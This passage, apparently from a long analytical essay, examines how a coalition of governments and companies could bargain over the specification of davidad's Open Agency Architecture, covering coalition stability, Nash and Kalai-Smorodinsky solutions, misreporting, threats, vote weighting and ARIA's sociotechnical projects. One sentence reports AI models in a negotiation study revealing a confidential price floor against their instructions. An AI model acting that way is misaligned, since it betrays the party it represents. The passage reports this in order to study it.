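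If the benefit of each effort were only 0.00501, all 200 would have to cooperate before any of them gained, and they could sustain the agreement, but each would gain just 0.002. Barrett also finds in *A Theory of International Co-operation* that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and that global cooperation is stable only when its gains are small. Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that the consensus on small coalitions rests on particular mathematical examples, so it may not hold for every problem.

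These results are less damaging to the OAA than to a climate treaty. Davidad's plan needs only enough decision-makers to take effect, and today that could mean two governments and a handful of companies. Such a coalition might survive even if 180 countries paid nothing. It becomes more fragile as AI gets cheaper and more parties can build a dangerous system, because each new party must either join or stay out of the race.

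Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, finds that states struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate fairly easily. Negotiators do best when they can change the incentives so that each state wants to do what the others do. Appendix B attempts this by using research to make the safe path shorter and more profitable, until a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

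A treaty can also reduce the risk of joining first. Many environmental agreements take effect only after a minimum number of countries have joined, and Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice explain in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* why governments tempted to free-ride would still agree to such a rule. Under this rule, a government in davidad's game that signed while its rival refused could keep racing. It would get 0.28 instead of 0.08, so it would lose nothing by signing. His implementation-adequate coalition could likewise impose no restrictions until enough of the important parties had signed. The rule protects a government from a rival that openly stays out, but not from one that signs and cheats.

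William Nordhaus's proposal for climate clubs adds a penalty, a tariff that members charge on imports from non-members. In Appendix B, penalizing a player by about 0.05 for racing while the other builds safely would lower the necessary trust from 57% to 50%. That penalty is a twentieth of the value of winning a mainstream race, but it could still be far larger than the cost of any ordinary tariff. The penalty would also have to take effect before the racer wins.

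*Coalition-structured Governance Improves Cooperation To Provide Public Goods* finds that several overlapping voluntary coalitions sustain more cooperation than one inclusive regime when nobody can enforce the rules. Members learn from smaller agreements that cooperation benefits them. States could use this approach for testing standards, incident reports and shared safety research, where a partial agreement still does some good. It would be harder to apply to the OAA's final stage, because overlapping coalitions would still have to choose one top-level policy and trust whoever ran it.

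## How stakeholders would bargain over the specification

After a coalition forms, its members still have to agree on what its single top-level policy should do. Davidad lists the stages a disagreement would go through, and an invented dispute shows how they fit together. Government A wants the system to switch off any data centre where somebody is training a dangerous AI. Government B does not want an outside system to interfere with computers on its territory without permission.

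### From a wish to a vote

The agenda-setting system would first help the two governments' representatives decide whether the matter is open to negotiation. B might refuse to discuss its military computers but agree to discuss commercial data centres. According to Kolly and Segerie, the system also selects the next goal for the elicitors to formalise and the next phenomenon for the modellers to add. Anyone who could influence the system would have some control over which disputes the parties settled before time ran out.

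Elicitors would then turn each wish into a desideratum, a function that scores a whole sequence of events by how desirable it is. B's desideratum might count the computers on its territory that the system alters without recorded permission. The elicitors that look for loopholes might show B a future that satisfies this rule as written, in which the system alters no computers but cuts off the electricity to the town around them. B would then add a rule about electricity.

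B's rule also depends on how the world-model defines a computer, territory and permission. If modellers later added training runs spread across thousands of office machines, the old wording might not cover them. Davidad therefore wants a second version-control system for preferences. Stakeholders would "rebase" their goals whenever the world-model changed, much as programmers reapply their edits on top of a changed original. A small country without the staff to keep up might end up with rules that no longer protected what it cared about.

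Reinforcement learning would next search for policies that do well under different weightings of the two governments' goals. If A's goals got most of the weight, the result might be a policy that switches off a suspect data centre within an hour. A more even weighting might produce a policy that warns B and waits two days, and a weighting in B's favour might produce one that acts only with B's consent. The bargaining solver would calculate how much each government values each policy and pick one.

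Both governments would then get a report on the proposed policy and a forecast of the world without it. B might dislike any interference but still prefer two days' warning to a world in which nobody stops dangerous training. Finally, they would vote. Davidad suggests requiring a weighted majority, or using any other procedure that a weighted majority prefers. He does not explain what happens if the vote fails. If the members went back to the solver, a majority could keep rejecting compromises until it got one it liked, and the minority would lose much of the protection the solver was supposed to give it.

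### Two rules for choosing a policy

Davidad asks the solver for a "Pareto-optimal bargaining solution" but does not specify which one. All three policies in the example could be Pareto-optimal, since moving from any one to another makes one government worse off. The solver needs another rule to choose among them, and economists have two well-known ones.

John Nash proposed his in 1950. Let u_A and u_B be what the parties get from a policy, and d_A and d_B what they get if bargaining fails, which is the disagreement point. Among the policies that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, the Nash solution is the one with the largest product of gains:

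(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks an option when another would make one party better off without making anyone worse off. It treats parties in identical positions identically. Its choice does not depend on the units each party uses for its utility, and it stays the same when an option the rule would not have chosen is removed.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky dropped the last condition in 1975. Their solution takes into account the best that each party could have hoped for. Let m_A be the most A could get from any agreement that leaves B no worse off than disagreement, and define m_B in the same way. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

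(u_A − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (u_B − d_B) / (m_B − d_B)

Now give the three policies some numbers, with a disagreement point of 2 for each government.

| Policy | A gets | B gets | A's gain | B's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off within an hour | 8 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Warn B and wait two days | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Act only with B's consent | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The Nash solution is to warn B and wait. But suppose A could get 5.5 by itself, perhaps because it is close to building its own system. A would then leave rather than accept the 4 it gets from acting only with consent, so that policy is ruled out. A's gains over leaving are 2.5 from switching off within an hour and 0.5 from waiting. Multiplying these by B's gains gives 2.5 for switching off and 1.5 for waiting, so the solution changes to switching off within an hour, which gives A 8 and B 3. The bargain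 favors the party best able to leave, even though A has not left and the policies are the same as before.

Fear of the race would weaken A's position again. If A thought that going alone carried a 50% chance of a catastrophe worth 0, the expected value of going alone would fall from 5.5 to 2.75. The products would then be 5.25, 9.75 and 6.25, and waiting would win. To get leaders to join, the OAA needs them to believe that even the winner of the race is in danger. That belief would also get the weaker members better terms.

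### What randomisation adds

None of the three policies gives both governments the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Waiting comes closest, with 67% for A and 60% for B. If the solver can also choose lotteries between policies, it can reach average outcomes between those of the individual policies. The Nash solution is then a lottery with a 75% chance of waiting and a 25% chance of acting only with consent. It gives each government 5.5 on average and raises the product of their average gains to 12.25, from 12 under waiting alone. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution chooses waiting with probability 10/11 and acting only with consent with probability 1/11. A gets about 5.82 on average and B about 5.18, which gives both the same fraction of their largest possible gains, 6 for A and 5 for B.

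Lotteries are most useful when there is no middle option. For example, two governments that disagree about whether to release nanobots can agree on the probability of releasing them. Davidad suggests taking the random numbers from drand, a public network of computers run by separate organisations. Anyone can check its numbers, and no single operator can predict or manipulate them, so neither government has to trust the other to run the lottery.

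However, his plan has the solver make the draw before the vote, so the loser would already know it had lost and could vote against the result. If a failed vote led to a new draw, a majority could keep voting no until it won. Members would do better to vote on the lottery before the draw and bind themselves to accept whatever it picks.

### Comparing utilities

Nobody can directly check whether B's 5 means as much as A's 5. Kolly and Segerie list measuring each stakeholder's gains and losses among the plan's unsolved political problems. The Nash solution avoids part of this problem, because if A multiplied all its numbers by ten, including its disagreement point, all three products would grow tenfold and the same policy would win. A solver that added up utilities would be much easier to exploit. The three policies all total 11 now, but multiplying A's numbers by ten would change the totals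 to 83, 65 and 47, and A's favourite would win.

A solver that ignores units also ignores real differences in what is at stake. The table could be the same even if B's survival were at stake but only A's convenience. The specification's prohibitions could partly make up for this. For instance, if every policy has to leave everyone with at least their previous standard of living, the parties bargain only over gains above that standard.

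### Lying about preferences

B can also gain by understating how much it likes the compromise. If it values waiting at 5 but reports 4, the products become 6 for switching off within an hour, 8 for waiting and 10 for the consent policy. The solver then picks the consent policy, which B really values at 7. A can also lie, and if it reports 3.5 for waiting and 3 for consent while B is honest, switching off wins. If both tell these lies, the products are 6, 3 and 5, which puts the compromise last. Switching off wins again, and B gets 3 instead of the 5 it would have got if both had been honest.

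A better bargaining formula would not remove the temptation to misreport preferences. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no rule without an outside subsidy can in general ensure that both report honestly, both take part voluntarily and every worthwhile trade happens.

The OAA's procedure makes lying harder. Stakeholders would describe the outcomes they want, and the solver would calculate from those descriptions how much they value each policy. B would have to guess which false goal would lower the compromise's score without also lowering the score of the policy B prefers. Version control would record any convenient last-minute change. But every member may audit the world-model, so B could probably train policies on its own copy and find out which lies would benefit it.

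B's calculation would be even easier if A's AI tools revealed what A would accept. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), AI models negotiated a price, and the seller's minimum was $225,000. Several small OpenAI models playing the seller revealed their minimum early, against their instructions. Human negotiators settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range, while two of the models moved towards $225,000 whether they were buying or selling. Newer models may be less likely to reveal confidential information, but a government would want proof of that before telling an elicitor what it would really accept.

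### Threats

A government can also improve its terms by making failure worse for the other side. Suppose A threatens to cut off B's supply of chips if the talks collapse, which would lower B's disagreement payoff from 2 to −2. The products become 30, 28 and 18, so A gets its favourite policy. The result would be the same even if carrying out the threat lowered A's own payoff by half a point. In 1953 Nash extended his theory so that the parties choose their threats before they bargain.

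Members could respond by fixing the disagreement point before the talks begin, perhaps using a forecast from the report on where the world is heading. The solver would then ignore any threats made later. This would not help against older threats, such as export controls already in force.

It would also ignore genuine alternatives that turned up after the forecast, though this may matter less than it seems. If A could get 5.5 alone but the solver still used the forecast of 2, the solver would choose waiting, which gives A 6, so A would stay. The coalition has to give its strongest member slightly more than that member could get by leaving, but it does not have to add a share of the remaining gains.

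### Stakeholders who expect different futures

Stakeholders may also disagree because they expect different things to happen. In the governance annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, davidad proposes to collect "even differing world-models" from the stakeholders and bargain over policies anyway. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out what a Pareto-optimal policy looks like when the parties' beliefs differ.

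The economist John Harsanyi proved that if all parties have the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell show that this fails when beliefs differ, using the example of two people about to share a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, and neither cares about the colour.

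If a robot splits the cake equally, Alice and Bob each get 20. It could instead give the whole cake, worth 30, to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers the bet to an equal split. No fixed pair of weights would lead the robot to make the bet.

In general, a Pareto-optimal policy has to judge each party's interests by that party's own world-model. It also has to keep changing the priority it gives them:

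priority of party j = w_j × P_j(everything observed so far, given the actions taken)

Here w_j is the party's starting weight and P_j is the probability that its world-model assigned to what the system has since observed. Priority shifts to the party whose predictions come true. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and an event occurs to which A's model assigned 90% and B's model assigned 10%. A's interests then count nine times as much as B's. After a second event like that, they count 81 times as much.

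Stakeholders A and B could reach a deal by making the policy depend on an event they predict differently. Suppose A expects inspectors to find secret training projects within five years and B expects them to find none. The policy could begin by acting only with B's consent and switch to A's preferred rule if the inspectors found something. B would agree because it expects no switch, and A would agree because it expects one within five years.

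Critch and Russell add the condition that the parties must still be willing to honour the contract after one of them has lost the bet. A government whose interests had fallen to one eighty-first the weight of its rival's would have strong reason to leave, and if the policy needed regular renewal, it could refuse to renew. The proof also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has stopped changing its mind in response to them, which may be optimistic for governments that keep their intelligence assessments secret. Some bets also can't reward the winner, since a party that predicts extinction gains nothing from being right.

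The coalition could handle safety limits more simply by requiring a proof that a policy is safe under every stakeholder's world-model, which fits the worst-case reasoning in the OAA's mathematics. If an action has a 1% chance of killing thousands under B's model and no chance under A's, the system doesn't take it, and neither side has to admit that it was wrong. But every pessimistic model would leave fewer policies to choose from, and B could submit an alarming model just to block a policy it disliked for other reasons. Somebody would have to decide which models were scientifically sound enough to count.

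### Why limits are easier to agree on than values

Davidad does not think the parties need to agree on what a good future looks like. He believes that success at this stage "does not require loading very much of human values" into the system. Kolly and Segerie report his example that you can protect people's hearing without deeply understanding music, by keeping sound below 80 decibels. Two governments with opposite tastes in music could both accept that limit.

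He also compares safety limits with laws. The same person may judge equivalent cases differently, yet societies have reduced serious harm by writing increasingly precise rules about what counts as definitely bad. He hopes the specification's prohibitions will work in the same way. To show that people can check long formal documents, he points out that at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines of Google's code. But a company's programmers mostly want the same thing from the code, whereas rival governments would be checking the specification for tricks.

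Even over a list of prohibitions, stakeholders would still have some disputes, including whether the system must stop other people from causing harm or only avoid causing it itself. Davidad suggests that for an initial period, while the system is building infrastructure on a planetary scale, the specification should count only the effects of the system's own actions. After that, the system would presumably have to keep total harm near zero, whoever caused it. A government planning a war would want to prolong the first period as much as possible, against its neighbour's wishes.

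The pivotal process, which also has to go into the specification, would be harder to agree on. Kolly and Segerie expect most desiderata to conflict, and they complain that the plan has a "political bargain in place of outer alignment", where negotiations replace the search for an objective that captures what people want. Even if A and B agreed on every prohibition, they could disagree about how closely the system may watch their laboratories, how much force it may use, and whether it may persuade their citizens. Some methods would also favour one side. Shutting down large data centres would hurt the country with the most of them, and persuasion might have more effect where people can read whatever they like.

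Davidad's two ambitions conflict here, because coarser limits are easier to agree on but specify less about how a very powerful system may carry out its task. Kolly and Segerie hope that most stakeholders would put survival first and that red-teaming would catch harmful goals, but they are unsure how robust the approach is.

Nearly two years after the OAA post, the bargaining solver was still an open research problem. In October 2024, Dalrymple's programme at ARIA offered £3.4 million for two to six teams to work for up to 18 months on the social side of Safeguarded AI. Suggested topics included how to handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, preferences and tolerance for risk, and how to find a policy that implements a bargaining solution without too many rounds of training.

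The same call asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which regulators already use for nuclear power and aviation. For each number of deaths, such a curve shows how often people will accept accidents that kill at least that many. Two governments might find it easier to bargain over a curve than over a single probability of harm, since one could accept more small accidents in return for fewer large ones.

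### The S-process

The S-process is the closest thing to a working model of the bargaining mechanism, and davidad's 2023 roadmap mentions it as a rough analogy. Andrew Critch, the co-author of the cake example, developed it with Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Funders choose several recommenders to read grant applications. Each recommender states how much good it would do to give each applicant an extra dollar, and each funder states in the same way how much to trust each recommender. A program uses these numbers to simulate how the money would be distributed. The recommenders meet, argue and revise their numbers.

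Twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round, for which Tallinn was the only funder. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), they recommended $34.33 million, compared with an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The three on the freedom track recommended $13.99 million, when the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. The three on the fairness track recommended only $1.8 million. So the procedure can handle large sums and strong disagreement, but its results can be far from what its organisers expected.

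The S-Process differs importantly from the OAA's solver. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. That round recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, although more than one recommender publicly disowned the grant. This approach is reasonable for charity, because a recommender who dislikes one grant can still support others. A coalition has only one top-level policy, and one government's support for nanobots would not make them acceptable to another that feared them.

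The recommenders also have no disagreement point, because they can't take their share of the money and leave. Tallinn has the final say, and an OAA coalition would have no equivalent of him unless one member dominated it. The S-process is probably a good way for laboratories to divide a research budget, which is one of the uses davidad has in mind, but it is probably a poor test of whether governments could share control of a single system.

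### AI help at the negotiating table

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) gives more direct evidence on whether AI can help people reach a compromise. In the experiment, 164 people played an online seller whose customer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey, and an AI model played the buyer. The two sides argued over a refund, hostile reviews and apologies, with an AI mediator, a human mediator or none. The human mediators were 50 novices recruited online, and the AI mediator ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show which mattered most to them, and the mediators could see both sides' points.

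The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than human mediators did and suggested significantly more trade-offs, such as exchanging a refund for the removal of a bad review. The evidence that they also helped people find better joint outcomes was weaker, since their advantage over human mediators in disputes with more room for trade was only marginally significant.

This modestly supports the agenda-setting system, which is meant to help representatives find terms they can discuss. But professional diplomats negotiate better than novices, and a seller who walked away lost a bonus of at most $3. The mediators also knew what both sides said they wanted, which is the information that rival governments have most reason to distort.

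*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tests something closer to what an elicitor would do. Thirty-eight students prepared for a simulated roommate conflict by talking with a mediator for eight to ten minutes. The mediator was an AI for 20 students and a person for the other 18. The study mainly measured the students' own ratings of their trust, confidence and preparedness. A government would care more about whether the preparation led to a better agreement.

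One side can also get a poor deal even when the overall results are good. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs that calculate probabilities in the same trading game. The programs pushed hard for profit and often refused offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and the language models accepted most of what they were offered, yet the total gains could look similar. In the data-centre dispute, all three policies total 11, so a test that measured only the total could not distinguish A's favourite from B's. A government would need to know how much an AI won for its own side before letting it negotiate on the government's behalf.

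Honest parties may also change their minds. Hale and Gratch asked their sellers to state their preferences again after the dispute. The average rank correlation between the two answers was only 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order, even though the sellers' bonuses had depended on their first answers. If priorities can shift this much during one dispute over a jersey, a coalition should be wary of fixing its members' preferences in a policy that runs for decades.

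## Who gets a seat and how much it counts

The data-centre dispute involved two governments that already had seats and knew what they wanted. A real coalition would first have to decide who its stakeholders are. Kolly and Segerie leave that question open, along with how stakeholders would be represented, how much weight each would get, and how to evaluate what each gains or loses in each scenario. Their list of possible stakeholders includes countries, religions, ethnicities, companies, generations and people who don't exist yet.

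Davidad accepts that the plan must specify "who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders". He gives citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples, but does not choose between them or say how much power either would have.

### Whose interests go into the specification

The categories on Kolly and Segerie's list overlap. A Catholic engineer in Brazil might be counted three times, through her government, her church and her employer, while a farmer with no church or company would be counted once. If every religion had one seat, a church could double its influence by splitting in two. Countries are easier to list, and each has a government that can sign a treaty. But some governments persecute part of their own population, and those people would need to be represented some other way.

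People who don't exist yet can't state a preference, so somebody has to guess it for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies but cannot overrule them. If a coalition weighted such an official's views by the number of people who might ever live, one person's guesses would outweigh the wishes of everyone alive.

Prohibitions avoid part of this problem. Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that the system harms anybody who would otherwise have been unharmed. The limit protects people from small and large countries equally, and nobody has to assign weights. But somebody still has to define the set of people the formula covers. If the set included only people alive at deployment, a system could satisfy the limit while making life much worse for people born later.

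A mathematical argument also supports consulting many people. Suppose an AI system divides 30 units of resources among electricity, clean water and fisheries. People value all three, but its designers specify only electricity and water. If its objective weights those two equally, it will give 15 units to each and none to fisheries, because any unit given to fisheries lowers its score. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang studied this kind of failure. According to Stanford HAI (2024), they argue that the formal case for taking AI safety seriously is also a case for wider participation. Marie-Therese Png of Oxford went further at a workshop described by Stanford Ethics in Society, arguing that only a fully global approach to participation can make AI safer.

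The argument is somewhat weaker for the OAA than for a system that maximises a single score, because most of the OAA's specification would consist of limits. A rule that keeps fish stocks above some level would protect them, but somebody has to know the rule is needed. The argument is also a better reason to consult many people than to give them equal votes. A fishing village could point out a missing rule without having a vote, but it would need one if the coalition's members ignored the warning.

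### Who would speak for them

Elected representatives answer to voters, but a coalition that admitted only them would exclude the Chinese government, whose cooperation the plan probably needs. If the founding coalition set the top-level policy's time limit at several decades, most of the leaders who approved the policy would leave office long before it expired.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery, usually with adjustments so that the group matches the population. Its members hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. It needs no election, so in principle it could include people from any country, though people from an autocracy might not feel free to disagree with their government.

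In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery from around the world, presented its conclusions to the UN climate conference in Glasgow. In an assembly of that size, each member stands for about 80 million people, and a country of 10 million would have about a 12% chance of having a member. Governments would probably not let such a body decide whether a powerful AI system may act on their territory. They might let it recommend how much risk is acceptable and keep the deployment decision for themselves.

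### Four ways to count votes

Davidad suggests that stakeholders approve a policy by weighted majority, but does not say what the weights should measure. Suppose a coalition has five member countries. A and B are the two governments from the data-centre dispute, C is large and poor, D makes equipment that chip factories need, and E is small and wants some system deployed soon. The table gives invented percentage weights on four possible bases.

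| | Population | One vote per country | Money paid | Power to obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 20 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 45 | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| C | 41 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| E | 1 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| **For switching off within an hour (A, D, E)** | 14 | 60 | 75 | 62 |
| **For acting only with B's consent (B, C, E)** | 87 | 60 | 35 | 40 |

If a policy needs more than half the votes, A's favourite policy fails and B's passes when votes are weighted by population. The reverse happens when votes are weighted by money or by power to obstruct. With one vote per country, both policies could pass because E supports either, so the result would depend on which one the bargaining solver proposed first. If a policy needed two-thirds of the votes, neither would pass with one vote per country or with votes weighted by power to obstruct.

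A country's weight is also a poor guide to its influence. One standard measure, the Banzhaf index, goes through every combination of yes and no votes by the other members and counts how often a country's own vote decides the result. For the same five countries and a simple majority, the shares of influence are:

| | Population | One vote per country | Money paid | Power to obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
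| A | 33% | 20% | 79% | 36% |
| B | 33% | 20% | 5% | 28% |
| C | 33% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| D | 0% | 20% | 5% | 28% |
| E | 0% | 20% | 5% | 4% |

A pays half the money and gets about four-fifths of the influence, because nothing can pass without it and it needs only one partner. B pays four times as much as C but has no more influence. Under population weights, any two of A, B and C can win, so A has as much influence as B with a quarter of the people, and the votes of D and E never matter. Before signing, a government would be wise to calculate its influence this way, as well as look at its percentage of the vote.

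Weighting votes by population comes closest to treating people equally, but it would let a dictator cast votes on behalf of millions of people he never consulted. One vote per country follows the rule of the UN General Assembly and reassures small states, but it gives a country of 10,000 people the same say as India, and a rich member could buy small countries' votes cheaply. Weighting by money, as Intelsat did, encourages members to pay, but it lets the richest buy control over a system that affects everyone.

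Power to obstruct is probably closest to what davidad had in mind for an implementation-adequate coalition, because members with that power could make the plan fail by leaving. But weighting votes this way would let a country gain votes by building more dangerous AI. The coalition could base the weights on each country's power at a date before the talks began, though they would become less accurate each year as AI got cheaper and other countries caught up.

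The bargaining solver could also use weights, for instance by counting one party's gain more than once when it multiplies the gains. In the data-centre dispute, counting B's gain twice changes the result from "warn B and wait" to "act only with B's consent". Counting A's gain twice changes nothing, but counting it three times selects A's favourite option. A seemingly modest change in weight can therefore decide the outcome before anyone votes.

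### Power and legitimacy

A coalition has to include the parties that could build or stop dangerous AI, and those parties will want rules that favour them. If C and the other populous countries could outvote A, A might leave and build its own system. A coalition of everyone except the leading developers could pass fair rules but be unable to enforce them.

But a coalition that only its strongest members accept has practical problems too. Its system might have to act in countries that had no say in the system's goals, and their governments could refuse it access or help a rival project. A newly elected government might also withdraw from a deal that its voters saw as an arrangement among foreign powers and AI companies. These dangers grow the longer the policy runs, so a coalition could perhaps manage with less legitimacy if its policy were short.

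The initial weights are very important because Davidad would let stakeholders replace weighted majority voting with any procedure that a weighted majority prefers. In the example, if votes followed power to obstruct, A and D would together have 60% and could block every reform. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a change to the UN Charter, and they have kept their vetoes since 1945. Powerful members might still give up votes to persuade others to join, but they have much less reason to do so once the others are in.

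The coalition could weight votes on more than one basis at once. The Council of the European Union passes most laws only if 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, agree. If the five countries required majorities by both population and power to obstruct, neither A's favourite policy nor B's would pass. The compromise of warning B and waiting would pass if A, B and E supported it, since together they hold 57% of the vote by population and 82% by power to obstruct. Requiring two majorities favours the compromise here, but it also makes deadlock more likely, and the race continues during a deadlock.

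Members could also use different rules for different decisions. They might let assemblies recommend limits on harm, give each country a veto over intrusive action on its own territory, and weight the final vote on deployment by each member's power to obstruct. B could then veto A's policy even after losing the vote. But stopping dangerous AI may sometimes require intrusive action in the country that would veto it, so the coalition would have to list exceptions to the veto in advance.

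A co-author of the 2023 explanation reviewed it about two years later in Kolly and Segerie's comment section. The reviewer thought davidad's plan could end the acute risk period in "a somewhat ethical/democratic way" compared with other plans, but found the lack of prototypes regrettable for anyone who wants the system's values to be democratic. The complaint is fair, because people can hardly form an informed opinion about a system without seeing a small version of it.

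### What ARIA did about it

Sociotechnical integration is Dalrymple's term for the work on how stakeholders would deliberate and decide. He first put it in the machine-learning part of the ARIA programme. In version 1.1 of his thesis, he made it a separate part, TA1.4, so that several academic groups could work on it in public. Its procedures would cover releases and publications as well as deployments.

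His diagram of the gatekeeper shows roughly where the public would take part. The results of collective deliberation go to an AI model that discusses risks and benefits with people and proposes changes to the specification. Other models talk with scientists and propose changes to the world-model, and humans review all the changes. This would let the public decide what counts as unacceptable harm while experts estimate how likely it is, though people who distrust the experts may also reject their estimates.

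Dalrymple also required the single organisation doing the machine-learning research to have a diverse board, which would decide whether to publish algorithms, models or code, or to offer products. The board's only mission would be to ensure that the expected benefits of AI to humanity substantially exceeded the risks, and the organisation could form partnerships only if they served that mission. ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning effort, so nobody tested the arrangement.

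OpenAI's experience suggests that such a board might struggle to make its decisions last. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board, whose duty was to humanity rather than to investors, used its legal authority to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that governed research for several states would probably need to control something harder to move than staff, such as the computers.

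Dalrymple's October 2024 call for proposals on TA1.4 invited work on how organisations that develop Safeguarded AI could keep the public's interests in view, and on how to share the benefits fairly if the technology automated people's jobs, perhaps through insurance for particular occupations. It suggested that a TA1.4 team might test the machine-learning body's governance by looking for ways to defeat it. Useful results could include rules for an organisation's bylaws. ARIA set aside a further £1 million for a later phase that would evaluate the technology's effects on society.

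Dalrymple's programme chose six teams:

| Project | Led by | What it could contribute to a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating safety preferences | Markus Brill, University of Warwick | Ways to combine different views of acceptable risk |
| Deliberative AI specifications and infrastructure | Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation | Procedures for public deliberation about the specification |
| Better formal models of society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute | Better descriptions of what people value |
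| Governance models for advanced AI research organisations | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations | Rules for the body that builds the system |
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI | Legal limits that members already recognise |
| Privacy-preserving safety verification | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham, and Yang Zhang, CISPA | Proofs that a member can check without seeing another's secrets |

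The last column is an interpretation of the project titles. None of them is about which countries or groups should have seats. Brill's methods, for example, could combine the preferences of a group of people, but somebody would have to choose the group first.

Several team leaders have published on related questions, though ARIA may not have funded the work. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their users ask them to. This would give a coalition a ready-made list of limits, but countries' laws conflict, and some are written by dictators. A 2025 framework by Ovadya and colleagues ranks AI organisations by how much decision-making power they have given to a democratic process. It distinguishes a company that asks for the public's views from one that has to follow them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman,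 Lowe et al., 2025) argues that a ranking of preferences leaves out too much of what people value and why. If this is right, the OAA's bargaining solver would have poor information, because it reduces each stakeholder's goals to numbers.

Ovadya had been working on deliberation for some time. He co-wrote *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan et al., 2023), which grew out of a forum that met at least every two weeks for seven months. The forum included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some people inside the leading laboratories were already interested in these methods.

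In version 2.0 of Dalrymple's thesis, Ammann writes that TA1.4 will have succeeded if specifications are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". She also points out that a proof's value depends on which parties are willing to act on it. A government that had no part in writing the specification could accept that the proof was correct and still refuse to allow the system.

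### Whether large groups can agree on rules for AI

Several experiments have tested whether ordinary people can agree on how AI should behave. In 2023 Edelman's institute asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond in difficult cases, such as when a user asks for advice about abortion. The researchers asked about the values behind people's answers and combined those values into what they call a moral graph. Republicans and Democrats came to agree on values the chatbot should use, although they still disagreed about abortion. Of the participants, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75% gained substantial respect for people on the other side of politics.

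This somewhat supports davidad's hope that people with different ideas of a good life can agree on a specification. But agreeing on how a chatbot should talk about abortion is much easier than agreeing on whether the state should allow it. Coalition members would face decisions more like the second kind, because their system would also act on the world.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tested public input on the rules for training a model. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on statements about how an AI should behave. The researchers turned those with broad support into a set of principles, which overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable. However, the method left out statements that divided people, and a coalition can't leave out the pivotal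 process just because its members disagree about it.

OpenAI did something similar in 2025 with more than 1,000 people from different parts of the world. It compared their judgments of AI responses with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to make, so the participants could influence the rules but not decide them. A government would hardly accept that position in a coalition.

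Google DeepMind ran the largest experiment on AI-mediated deliberation (Tessler et al., *Science*, 2024). It trained an AI system to read the opinions of a small group, draft a statement that all the members might support, and revise it after they criticised it. The 5,734 participants, all in Britain, preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators about 56% of the time. Groups were often less divided afterwards, and the successful statements took account of minority objections as well as the majority's view. A virtual citizens' assembly produced similar results.

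An elicitor or agenda-setting system could use the same method to draft clauses for many groups at once. But 56% is only a small advantage, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants all lived in one country and were not bound by what they agreed to. An AI that writes the compromise also has some power over its terms, so rival governments would want to inspect the model or each bring their own.

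Citizens' assemblies take longer than surveys and usually involve fewer people. In 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium chose 60 people by lottery to discuss AI over three weekends and presented their recommendations to policymakers. An assembly like this can show much better than a survey of 1,000 people what people conclude after they have time to learn about a subject. But the Belgian panel could only advise, and its members came from a single country with working courts and a free press.

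None of these experiments included governments that might go to war with one another or asked participants to decide how many votes each should have. A coalition could probably use the methods to settle a threshold for acceptable harm or to find gaps in a specification. But governments would still have to negotiate the weights first, knowing which rule favoured them.

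## What the plan asks of those who do not join

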